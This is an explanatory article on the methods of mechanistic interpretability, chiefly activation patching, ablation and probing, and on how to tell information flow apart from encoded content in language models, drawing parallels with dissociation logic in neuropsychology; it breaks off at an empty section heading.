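# Telling where information flows apart from what is encoded in a language model

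## How transformers move information and what patching measures

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the individual parts of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Its standard experiment on language models is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on one prompt, copies part of its internal state into a run on a different prompt, and looks at how the second output changes. If the output changes a lot, the copied part matters, but it is harder to tell what that part was doing. It might have held the answer word, held only the position of that word in the prompt, or determined which of several stored words the model reads out. Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem, because an injury can abolish an ability whether the injured tissue stored the knowledge or only passed it along.

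### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

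Heads and MLPs compute something from the vector at a position and add the result to it, rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token has a higher probability of coming next.

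Because of this additive design, a researcher who picks out one location (a head's output, say, or the residual stream at one layer and position) may be picking out several things at once. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands. Different components can therefore write to different subspaces, meaning small sets of directions within the same vector, and barely interfere with each other. What a component writes stays there unless a later one deletes it, so the residual stream at the word "Tower" can also carry information about other words.

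### One attention head

A head at position $i$ can draw on position $i$ and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Elhage and colleagues write its work in three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed. The head makes a value vector $v_j$ for each position, takes a weighted sum of them, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$ to get the output $h_i$ that it adds to the residual stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. They come from a separate calculation, in which the reading position supplies a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and each candidate position supplies a key $k_j = W_K x_j$:

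$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Real models also divide the dot products by a constant. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The query and key matrices act only through their product $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines how much the head reads from each position. The value and output matrices act only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it reads.

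The two are separate but easy to confuse, as a small example shows. Suppose a head at the end of a sentence reads from two earlier positions, the first holding "Mary" and the second "John". Let the first number in its output raise the logit of "Mary" and the second raise the logit of "John", and let $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged. The keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a query of (2.2, 0), the dot products are 2.2 and 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the attention weights are about 0.9 and 0.1.

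| | Weights | Value at position 1 | Value at position 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Query changed to (0, 2.2) | 0.1, 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Values exchanged | 0.9, 0.1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Both changes | 0.1, 0.9 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The new query makes the head attend to a different position, while exchanging the values keeps its attention on the same position but changes the value there. Either change produces the same output, which is all that the rest of the model receives from the head. Making both changes together cancels their effects, so the output stays as it was. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to intervene on the attention pattern and the values separately, for example by holding the pattern fixed while the values vary.

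Heads also affect each other through the residual stream. An early head's output can enter a later head's queries or keys and change where that head reads from, or enter its values and change what it copies. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that affect later heads through their queries. In a typical prompt from their task, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands over a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Certain heads write into the queries of later heads that copy names, turning their attention away from the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues describe this as communication by pointers, meaning that the heads pass on where a piece of information is without copying it.

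### Activation patching and path patching

An activation patching experiment takes three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version in which the researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. This is the donor run. In the second, the recipient run, the researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", and it answers "Rome". The researcher then repeats the recipient run with the saved activation inserted at one location. If the model now answers "Paris", that location matters for the difference between the two prompts.

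Patching measures only the effect of what differs between the donor and recipient prompts, so it doesn't reveal how the model handles what they share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a recipient prompt about the Colosseum. A donor prompt about the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while an Italian translation of the recipient prompt picks out the parts that track the language. Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some early work added random noise to the subject's token vectors instead of swapping in another subject. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found peak effects two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use.

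Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch between the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Patching from clean into corrupted ("denoising") tests whether a location is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching from corrupted into clean ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree completely. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that needs both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough to restore the behaviour, and corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

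Patching a head's output replaces its attention weights and values together, because the output is the weighted sum of the values. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches this sum just before $W_O$. This avoids a problem in models where several heads share keys and values, since changing those would affect every head that shares them. The paper also uses two controls worth copying. The first uses a donor that follows the same rule as the real donor but contains different tokens, so any effect that remains must come from content that does not depend on the tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit.

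An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to chosen later components. Wang and colleagues do this in four runs. The first two record activations on the recipient and donor prompts. The third runs the recipient prompt with one head's output taken from the donor and every other head held at its recipient value, and records the resulting value at the chosen target, such as the query of one later head. The fourth runs the recipient prompt with only that target value replaced, and the model recomputes whatever follows. This distinguishes two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through a later component B, or it may affect the output directly while B also reads A and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching can also miss relevant heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time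 on the Mary-and-John task, with logit difference as the metric, they detected only one of the three name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

### Ablation and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is often not a neutral change because later components may rely on the output's average value as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set determines what is removed. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over their task sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Resample ablation replaces the output with its value on another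 input, which is the same operation as noising.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as which name came first, from the activations at a location. It reads the activations without changing them, so its success shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. Reading and patching can also give different results. Lincroft and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer, to read the state at layer 20 on the word "Tower". The lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, yet patching that same state into the Colosseum prompt made the model answer "Paris".

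### The standard metrics

Most patching work scores the output by logit difference. For a correct answer $r$ and a competing answer $r'$,

$$LD = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$$

On the Mary-and-John task GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as whatever makes the model expect a name at all. To compare locations, researchers then rescale. In the form that *Test, then Route* (2026) uses, with its "base" run renamed the recipient run, recovery is

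$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

so that 0 means no movement and 1 means that the patched run has reached the donor's logit difference. If the donor scores +3, the recipient −3 and the patched run +1.5, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The formula can give a fairly high score to a patch that only breaks the model. Suppose that, with the same two runs, a patch damages the model so that both names end up with equal logits. The logit difference is then 0 and recovery is 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits. *Test, then Route* also counts how often the patched answer flips, but only where the two candidate answers together keep at least 0.30 of the probability.

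Flip counts alone are a coarse measure, because a component can contribute a lot without changing the model's answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both flip counts and logit difference, and argues that logit difference better reflects how well a patch worked. Raw probability is flawed for a different reason, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

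Interchange intervention accuracy is a stricter measure than movement toward the donor. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches one of its variables to a location in the network, and makes the same swap in both. The score is the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" without error. One hypothesis is that its first hidden unit stands for p. If the recipient has p false and q true, and the unit's value is replaced with its value from a donor where both are true, the algorithm outputs "true" but the network outputs "false". Across all sixteen pairings, calculated with the paper's weights, the two agree fifteen times, an accuracy of 0.94. The hypothesis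 about that unit is therefore slightly wrong, which tests on ordinary inputs could not have revealed because the network makes no mistakes on them.

### What a high recovery score leaves open

In the earlier example of a head with two positions, suppose the original row of the table is the recipient, one donor differs from it in the query, and another differs in the values. If the model's output depends only on this head, patching the head's output from either donor gives a recovery of exactly 1. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a change in where the head attended from a change in the values it read. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one site at a time cannot in general rule out interactions between heads. For this reason, we can't safely assume that a score measured at one head will hold in a circuit where something else has changed.

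The same ambiguity appears in a real model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small between two sentences that differed only in whether John or Mary gave the bag. Recovery was high at the repeated name in the early layers, then shifted to the final position around layers 7 and 8. This start and end were almost inevitable, because the repeated name is the only token that differs and the model's answer is read from the final position. Recovery is close to 1 both at the start, where the residual stream holds an input, and at the end, where it holds a finished answer.

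In between, two different mechanisms could produce the same plot. The model might detect at the repeated name that it is a repeat and send that fact forward, or it might send the name itself forward and only then exclude it from the candidates. Nanda says the plot tracks how information flows, "not what computation is done with that information". *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports a similar shift for questions about the relative positions of objects. After a swap of locations, recovery moves from the tokens that describe the scene to the tokens that name the objects in the question, then to the final token.

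A location can score well without contributing much of its own. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component may look critical because it gathers or amplifies a signal from upstream. Its high recovery would be a correct measurement, but a component that stored the answer could have the same score.

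## What it means to say that a location routes or encodes

A component that gathers a signal can get the same recovery score as the component that stores it, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to specify the claim before running the patch. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

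### Five claims about one location

A multiple-choice question can show how the claims differ. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use prompts like this one: the model is told that a box is brown and asked to pick its colour from A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). They hypothesise that the model first works out the position of the right option (fourth) and then fetches the letter at that position (D). This prompt is the recipient. The donor is a similar question with options labelled P, Q, R and S, where the second option is right, so the answer is Q.

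If patching a location carries over the answer letter, the model answers Q, which doesn't occur in the recipient prompt. If it carries over only the position, the model answers B, which is wrong for both prompts. The table gives the predictions for each claim in a clean case.

| Claim about the location | Probe | Ablation | Patch from the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property can be decoded there | Predicts the property on new prompts | No prediction | No prediction |
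| The model uses the property | Usually succeeds, but may miss an unusual code | Removing the property alone harms the task | Output changes if the donor differs in this property, and stays put if it differs only in others |
| It holds the payload | Reads the letter, wherever the option stood | The model loses the letter, though later heads attend where they did before | Q |
| It holds a pointer | Reads the position, whatever the letters | The model still picks one of the four letters, but often the wrong one | B |
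| It determines which stored value a later head reads | No prediction | The later head's attention changes, while the stored letters stay intact | B, because the later head now attends to the second option; holding its attention fixed brings back D |

The last three claims assume the second, because a payload or pointer that the model never reads has no effect to predict. The pointer and router claims both predict B, so the researcher can't distinguish them by the output alone and must also look at the later head's attention.

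The ablation column is the least dependable. Hu and colleagues note that when a researcher removes some heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Damage can also make a part look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with a permanent lesion there recover their song. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to disturbed circuits downstream.

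### Decodable and used

Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The final-layer result illustrates a familiar problem with probes, which is that they can find information that doesn't affect the answer. The middle-layer result is harder to deal with, because it means that a location can matter even when a probe fails there. The middle-layer tokens may carry an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute the count, but patching alone doesn't reveal what that signal is.

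Whether a direction that predicts a concept also influences the model's output depends partly on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that link a concept to its parent category. In Llama 3.1 8B, those directions both predicted the parent and influenced which word the model produced. In Qwen3 14B, they often predicted the parent reasonably well but only weakly influenced the model's output.

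Amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. Researchers remove the information the probe has found, leave the rest of the activation in place, and measure the model's behaviour. The original experiments found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the task. Amnesic probing is a better test than deleting the whole location, which also removes everything else there. It still needs care, because a property can be readable from a vector yet lie outside the subspace that drives the output.

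### A pointer is content too

Locations can't be sorted into those that encode and those that route, because a location that holds a pointer also encodes something. A location that holds "fourth", the position of the right option, encodes information just as much as one that holds its letter, "D". If the question had asked for the position instead of the letter, "fourth" would have been the answer, and therefore the payload. The claim that a location "holds content" is therefore incomplete without a named variable, such as the position of the right option.

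*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reaches a similar view from the philosophy of mind, using three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. The paper's example is a small circuit that takes two pairs of pictures and checks whether the relation within one pair (same or different) matches the relation within the other. One of its internal variables records whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. If an experimenter forces this variable to "different" while both faces are smiling, the circuit gives the wrong answer. The variable represents sameness of expression because of what sets it and what it affects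 in the circuit.

Patching a pointer does much the same thing. It puts "second" into a run where the correct option is fourth, and the model then answers B, an error specific enough to identify the variable.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this account's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent. It also objects to tying representation to one task, because doing so makes the resulting claims much less general. The second objection seems right about content, since a researcher would like to say that a location holds the position of the right option whatever the question is. It doesn't apply to the labels "pointer" and "payload", because "fourth" is a pointer under one question and a payload under another.

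A claim that a location routes information is incomplete unless it names the component that reads the location. A position encoded there may determine where one letter-copying head attends without affecting a neighbouring head. A location can also route without encoding a position. Suppose a question with two options asks which colour the box is *not*, and some location records only the presence of "not". Changing that record would send the letter-copying head to the other option. The location would then encode the negation and route through its effect on that head.

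A full claim might then be that the residual stream at the last token in layer 15 holds the position of the right option and determines which option a particular head in layer 18 reads. Both parts can be true of the same location, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

### How factual recall mixed up the roles

Research on where language models store facts shows what happens when claims about a location's role are imprecise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's token vectors in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one internal state of GPT-2 XL at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's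 last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Tracing by itself doesn't show whether the restored state holds the fact ("Seattle") or only the subject's identity, which later layers would use to look the fact up. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring the state while freezing the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. This fits a lookup in the middle MLPs, with the residual stream below them holding the input and the stream above them already containing the result. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store the fact and that attention in higher layers copies it to the last token.

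They then tried to confirm the storage site by editing it. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs a different fact about the subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. It had a 99.8% success rate on a standard set of edits.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where such edits succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised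 this to 94.8%.

Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when they tried four editing methods and five versions of the problem, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing still never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The link was clearest when the edit, like the tracing, had to work on a prompt with a noised subject.

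Their suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over several others. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They conclude that tracing measures where the model carries information, whereas editing success measures where an intervention can best change it. It was a mistake to treat a successful edit at a location as confirmation that the model carries the information there. The edit shows that later components will use information written at that location, but the original information may have been elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the poor correlation doesn't refute Meng and colleagues' account of what the traced states contain.

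In a later reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that part of the problem is measuring only the output, because output-based tracing favours the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer over the ones that look it up. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they looked for layers where a probe became much more accurate at naming the athlete's sport. For more varied facts, they first identified the extraction components, then used path patching to find the MLPs that feed them. Edits to those lookup MLPs held up better than edits guided by output tracing when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form or tried to retrain the old facts into the model. Guo and colleagues measured whether an edit lasts, while Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether it works at all, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that localization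 can guide editing when it targets a named intermediate variable.

### Where a signal is written and where it is gathered

Weight Patching, proposed by Sun and colleagues in 2026, studies storage by swapping weights instead of activations. It needs a base model and a further-trained version with the same architecture, in this case one trained to follow instructions. The researcher keeps the prompt fixed, copies one component's weights from the trained version into the base model, and measures how far an internal state in the middle-to-late layers moves toward a direction that represents the instruction. This movement is scaled in the same way as recovery, with the trained model in place of the donor.

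A component that only passes a signal along should score low, because the base model's earlier layers give it no signal to pass. Activation patching lacks this safeguard, because the activation it inserts already contains whatever the trained model's earlier layers supplied.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-3B with an instruction to write in capital letters. Activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching mostly picked out MLP neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly hurt performance, but transplanting those heads into the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons also reduced performance, and transplanting them recovered much of it. Sun and colleagues then traced backwards from the top 20 heads to the neurons supplying each one. On average, Weight Patching had independently found 51%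 of these neurons, although the figure was 35% across all six instructions they studied.

This is good evidence that the heads depend on something written earlier, but "written" here covers only what differs between the two models. The method would not detect a store that both share, and Sun and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. For attention heads, they swap only the query and output matrices, because several heads often share keys and values. If the extra training changed what a head copies by altering its value matrix, the test would not detect that either.

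They call the middle-layer heads "aggregation/routing" modules, partly because these heads attend to the instruction much more than the matching heads in the base model do. This shows where the heads read from. To call them routers in the fifth claim's sense, one would also have to show that they determine what some later component reads.

### Moving a head's state into another prompt

Many papers assign a role to an attention head because ablating it hurts performance and a probe can read the relevant information from it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues that this evidence isn't enough, and separates four properties. A head is necessary if zeroing its output hurts one kind of task more than others. Its activation is decodable if a probe can read the task or operation from it. The damage is reversible if putting the head's own activation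 back into the same prompt repairs it. Transfer, the most demanding property, requires that moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model carry out the operation from the original prompt.

The transfer test depends on its control donors. Suppose the recipient prompt asks for a subtraction and the main donor asks for an addition. One control donor also asks for a subtraction, but with different wording or numbers. Another asks for a different operation that gives the recipient's answer. If this same-answer donor moves the scores about as much as the main donor does, Quirke attributes the movement to the answer or to the general state of the prompt rather than to the requested operation. One further check inserts the recipient's own activation, which should change nothing, and another inserts a random change of matching size.

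Qwen2.5-7B's handling of clock times shows why the controls matter. Zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. For the most important of these heads, restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%. A patching test did not confirm that this head selects the requested operation, although the restoration results suggest it. Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, but a control donor with the same computation as the recipient raised it by 1.338. Even badly formatted distractor answers became more likely, so the patch had carried over the general context of the donor prompt.

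Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads, across three models, that were necessary, decodable and repairable from the prompt side but failed the transfer test. One date-handling head in Mistral-7B completely repaired its own damage but shifted the donor's answer by only 0.001 in another prompt.

These failures don't prove that the heads represent nothing, because the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the transfer method has worked only under easier conditions. When Quirke added a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, an override worked in one of three training runs.

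A head could also hold a real pointer and still fail a transfer test, because a pointer such as "fourth" means the same thing in two prompts only if both list their options in the same way. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against a reusable instruction to add or subtract, but weaker evidence against other kinds of content.

### Scoring circuits and variables separately

Mueller and colleagues build the distinction between flow and content into MIB by giving it two tracks with separate scores. In the circuit track, a method proposes a set of components and the connections between them, and the evaluators replace everything outside that set with activations from a counterfactual prompt. With $m$ for the logit difference, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything replaced, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

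$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The evaluators calculate faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find small circuits with strong performance. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so it also grows when circuits outperform the model, and 0 is ideal.

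The causal-variable track tests claims about what a location encodes. A method proposes that some features of an activation represent a named variable, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the model's behavior fits that hypothesis. In the multiple-choice task, the position hypothesis predicts B and the letter hypothesis predicts Q, so the same result can't support both.

A method can do very well on one track while the matching hypothesis fails on the other. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the best circuits had a distance that rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Yet when Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition, the best accuracy at any layer was 65%. The model may not have such a variable, or may encode it in a way their methods can't detect.

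The multiple-choice results are better. At the best layer of the same model, swapping the whole residual stream vector matched the letter hypothesis 100% of the time and the position hypothesis 68% of the time. Distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions to match the proposed variable, kept the letter match at 100% and raised the position match to 91%. Mueller and colleagues say that whole-vector swaps do poorly on average because both variables then share the same features.

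They found a similar mixture in the Mary-and-John task, where four GPT-2 heads make the name-copying heads attend less to the repeated name. When they matched whole heads to variables, the best match paired three of the heads with the repeated name's position and the fourth with its identity. Matching directions within the heads instead gave a closer fit. The four heads therefore route information and also encode two separate facts about the repeated name.

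## What single and double dissociations show

When Quirke zeroed five heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's performance fell much further on clock times than on anything else. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one task and spares, or nearly spares, another. They have long inferred from such results that the damaged part of the brain is specific to the impaired task, and they have also worked out when that inference fails.

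### Teuber's two questions

Damage to both temporal lobes makes people and animals worse at visual discrimination, which is telling things apart by sight. In a 1955 paper that Davies (2010) examines closely in *Double Dissociation*, the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber separated two questions about what this finding shows. The first, localisation, is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and no other area, and the second, dedication, is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination.

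Karl Lashley's experiments on rats showed that a function can be localised in a brain area that is not dedicated to it. Rats that had learned to tell bright from dark lost the habit only after damage to the area striata, at the back of the brain, so brightness discrimination was localised there. But the area was not dedicated to brightness discrimination, because destroying it also abolished the rats' ability to run a maze, as did destroying any other area of equal size.

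Suppose now that temporal damage impairs discrimination by sight and leaves discrimination by touch intact. This is only weak evidence that the damaged tissue is dedicated to sight, because both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with sight more vulnerable to its loss. Another of Lashley's results illustrates the problem. Rats could no longer run a complex maze once they had lost more than 15% of the cortex, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. A rat missing 30% would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one, which wouldn't show that the brain has a separate system for simple mazes. The psychologist Tim Shallice later gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, because rare words are harder.

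Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite problem. In a double dissociation, as he defined it, patient A is normal on one task (touch, say) and impaired on another (sight), while patient B, whose damage is somewhere else, shows the reverse. B's normal sight suggests that the area serving sight does not extend to the site of B's damage. Because B's touch is impaired while sight is spared, the result also suggests that touch is not simply more resistant to damage than sight. The same reasoning applies with the patients exchanged.

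Specificity doesn't follow logically from a double dissociation, as Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968, so Teuber overstated the case in calling the pattern necessary for "conclusive proof" of specificity. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn.

### HM and KF

The best-known pair of patients comes from research on memory. HM had severe epilepsy, and in 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes. Afterwards he retained almost nothing new. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report that after six months in a job he could not describe the work or the place. His IQ in 1962 was 118, but his score on the matching memory scale was 64. He made no progress in 215 attempts at a maze that comparable people master in fewer than 25.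 Yet he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is rather low for someone of his intelligence but essentially normal.

KF had the opposite problem. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) described his case eleven years after a motorcycle accident injured the left side of his brain. He correctly repeated 12 of 20 pairs of spoken digits but 1 of 20 strings of four. Yet he learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people averaged nine, and he remembered seven of the words two months later. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 for his age group.

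A patient might fail to repeat digits because he mishears them or has trouble speaking, so Warrington and Shallice tested both possibilities. They read out lists of twenty digits, one per second, and asked KF to tap each time he heard a particular one. He made one error in 80 digits, so he was hearing them correctly. He did no better overall when he pointed to printed digits instead of saying them. When he saw the digits rather than heard them, he got 19 of 20 pairs right, so his difficulty was largely confined to speech he heard.

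The dominant theory of the 1960s put short-term and long-term memory in series. In the best-known version, Atkinson and Shiffrin's "modal model" of 1968, information passes from the senses into a short-term store and then into long-term memory. HM fits this theory well, since he could have lost the later stage and kept the earlier one. KF doesn't, because if new information has to pass through the short-term store, severe damage to that store should impair learning too. When Elizabeth Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

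KF's single dissociation was enough evidence against that theory, because the theory ruled out a dissociation in that direction. But KF's results alone could be explained by a single memory system that does both jobs, if repeating digits demands more of it than learning words. HM's results are needed to counter this explanation, because he could do the supposedly harder task but not the easier one. Together, the two cases favoured a model in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the store that people use to repeat digits.

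*Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes a further difficulty with the modal model. In that model, the short-term store also handles reasoning and decisions, so patients like KF should have struggled with everyday life, but they didn't. Baddeley and Graham Hitch imitated the deficit in healthy students by having them repeat up to eight digits while they solved reasoning problems. The students slowed down by about 50% but still made errors only about 5% of the time. Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with three components: one that controls attention, one that briefly holds speech sounds, and one that holds visual and spatial information.

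Later work on both halves of the dissociation showed that "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" were broader labels than the original tests could support. PV, an Italian patient with a deficit like KF's, learned pairs of Italian words at a normal rate, but she learned none of eight Russian translations in the time healthy people took to learn them all. Her long-term learning was intact for familiar words but not for unfamiliar sounds. *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, a study of five amnesic patients, concludes that accurate short-term memory for relations depends on an intact hippocampus, a structure within the region that HM's surgeon removed.

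The dissociation also doesn't show whether KF's injury destroyed a store or cut a pathway. His symptoms closely resembled conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but can't repeat it. The neurologist Norman Geschwind attributed it to damage in a tract of fibres connecting the temporal and frontal lobes. Warrington and Shallice thought KF had lost storage capacity, but they based this on further experiments, not on the contrast with amnesia. Under either account, he would fail to repeat digits and still learn words. A double dissociation between two attention heads would leave the same question open, because a head that stores information and a head that routes it can each be necessary for one task and irrelevant to another.

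### What the inference assumes

HM and KF also illustrate how the argument's purpose changed. Teuber wanted to assign functions to places in the brain, and his definition required the two patients to have damage at different sites. Cognitive neuropsychologists, whose field emerged in the 1960s, try to identify the mind's components regardless of where they are, and their usual definition drops that requirement. They need some assumptions to infer the components of a normal mind from injured patients.

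Inferences from dissociations assume that the mind has somewhat independent components. They also assume subtractivity, which in Max Coltheart's formulation means that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". If KF's brain had built a new learning system after his accident, his good learning would reveal little about how healthy people learn. Subtractivity does allow a patient to use surviving components in new ways, as KF probably did. He repeated 8 of 30 pairs of digits when they came at two per second, and 29 of 30 when they came at one every two seconds. Warrington and Shallice attribute the improvement to long-term memory, which has more chance to help when the digits come slowly. A score on a "short-term memory task" can therefore depend partly on long-term memory, especially in a patient who has little else to rely on.

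The assumption of universality is that all healthy people have the same components connected in the same way, although some people's components may work better than others'. Without it, HM and KF might differ because their memories were organized differently before their injuries. The damage itself varies between patients, even those with the same diagnosis, which is why Alfonso Caramazza argued against averaging patients' scores and why much of the field works with single cases.

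A researcher who ablates a language model has two advantages. Two ablated copies of the same model had identical weights before ablation, and ablation cannot add new components. The remaining components may still behave differently, because they now receive inputs they would not normally get.

### One system under two levels of damage

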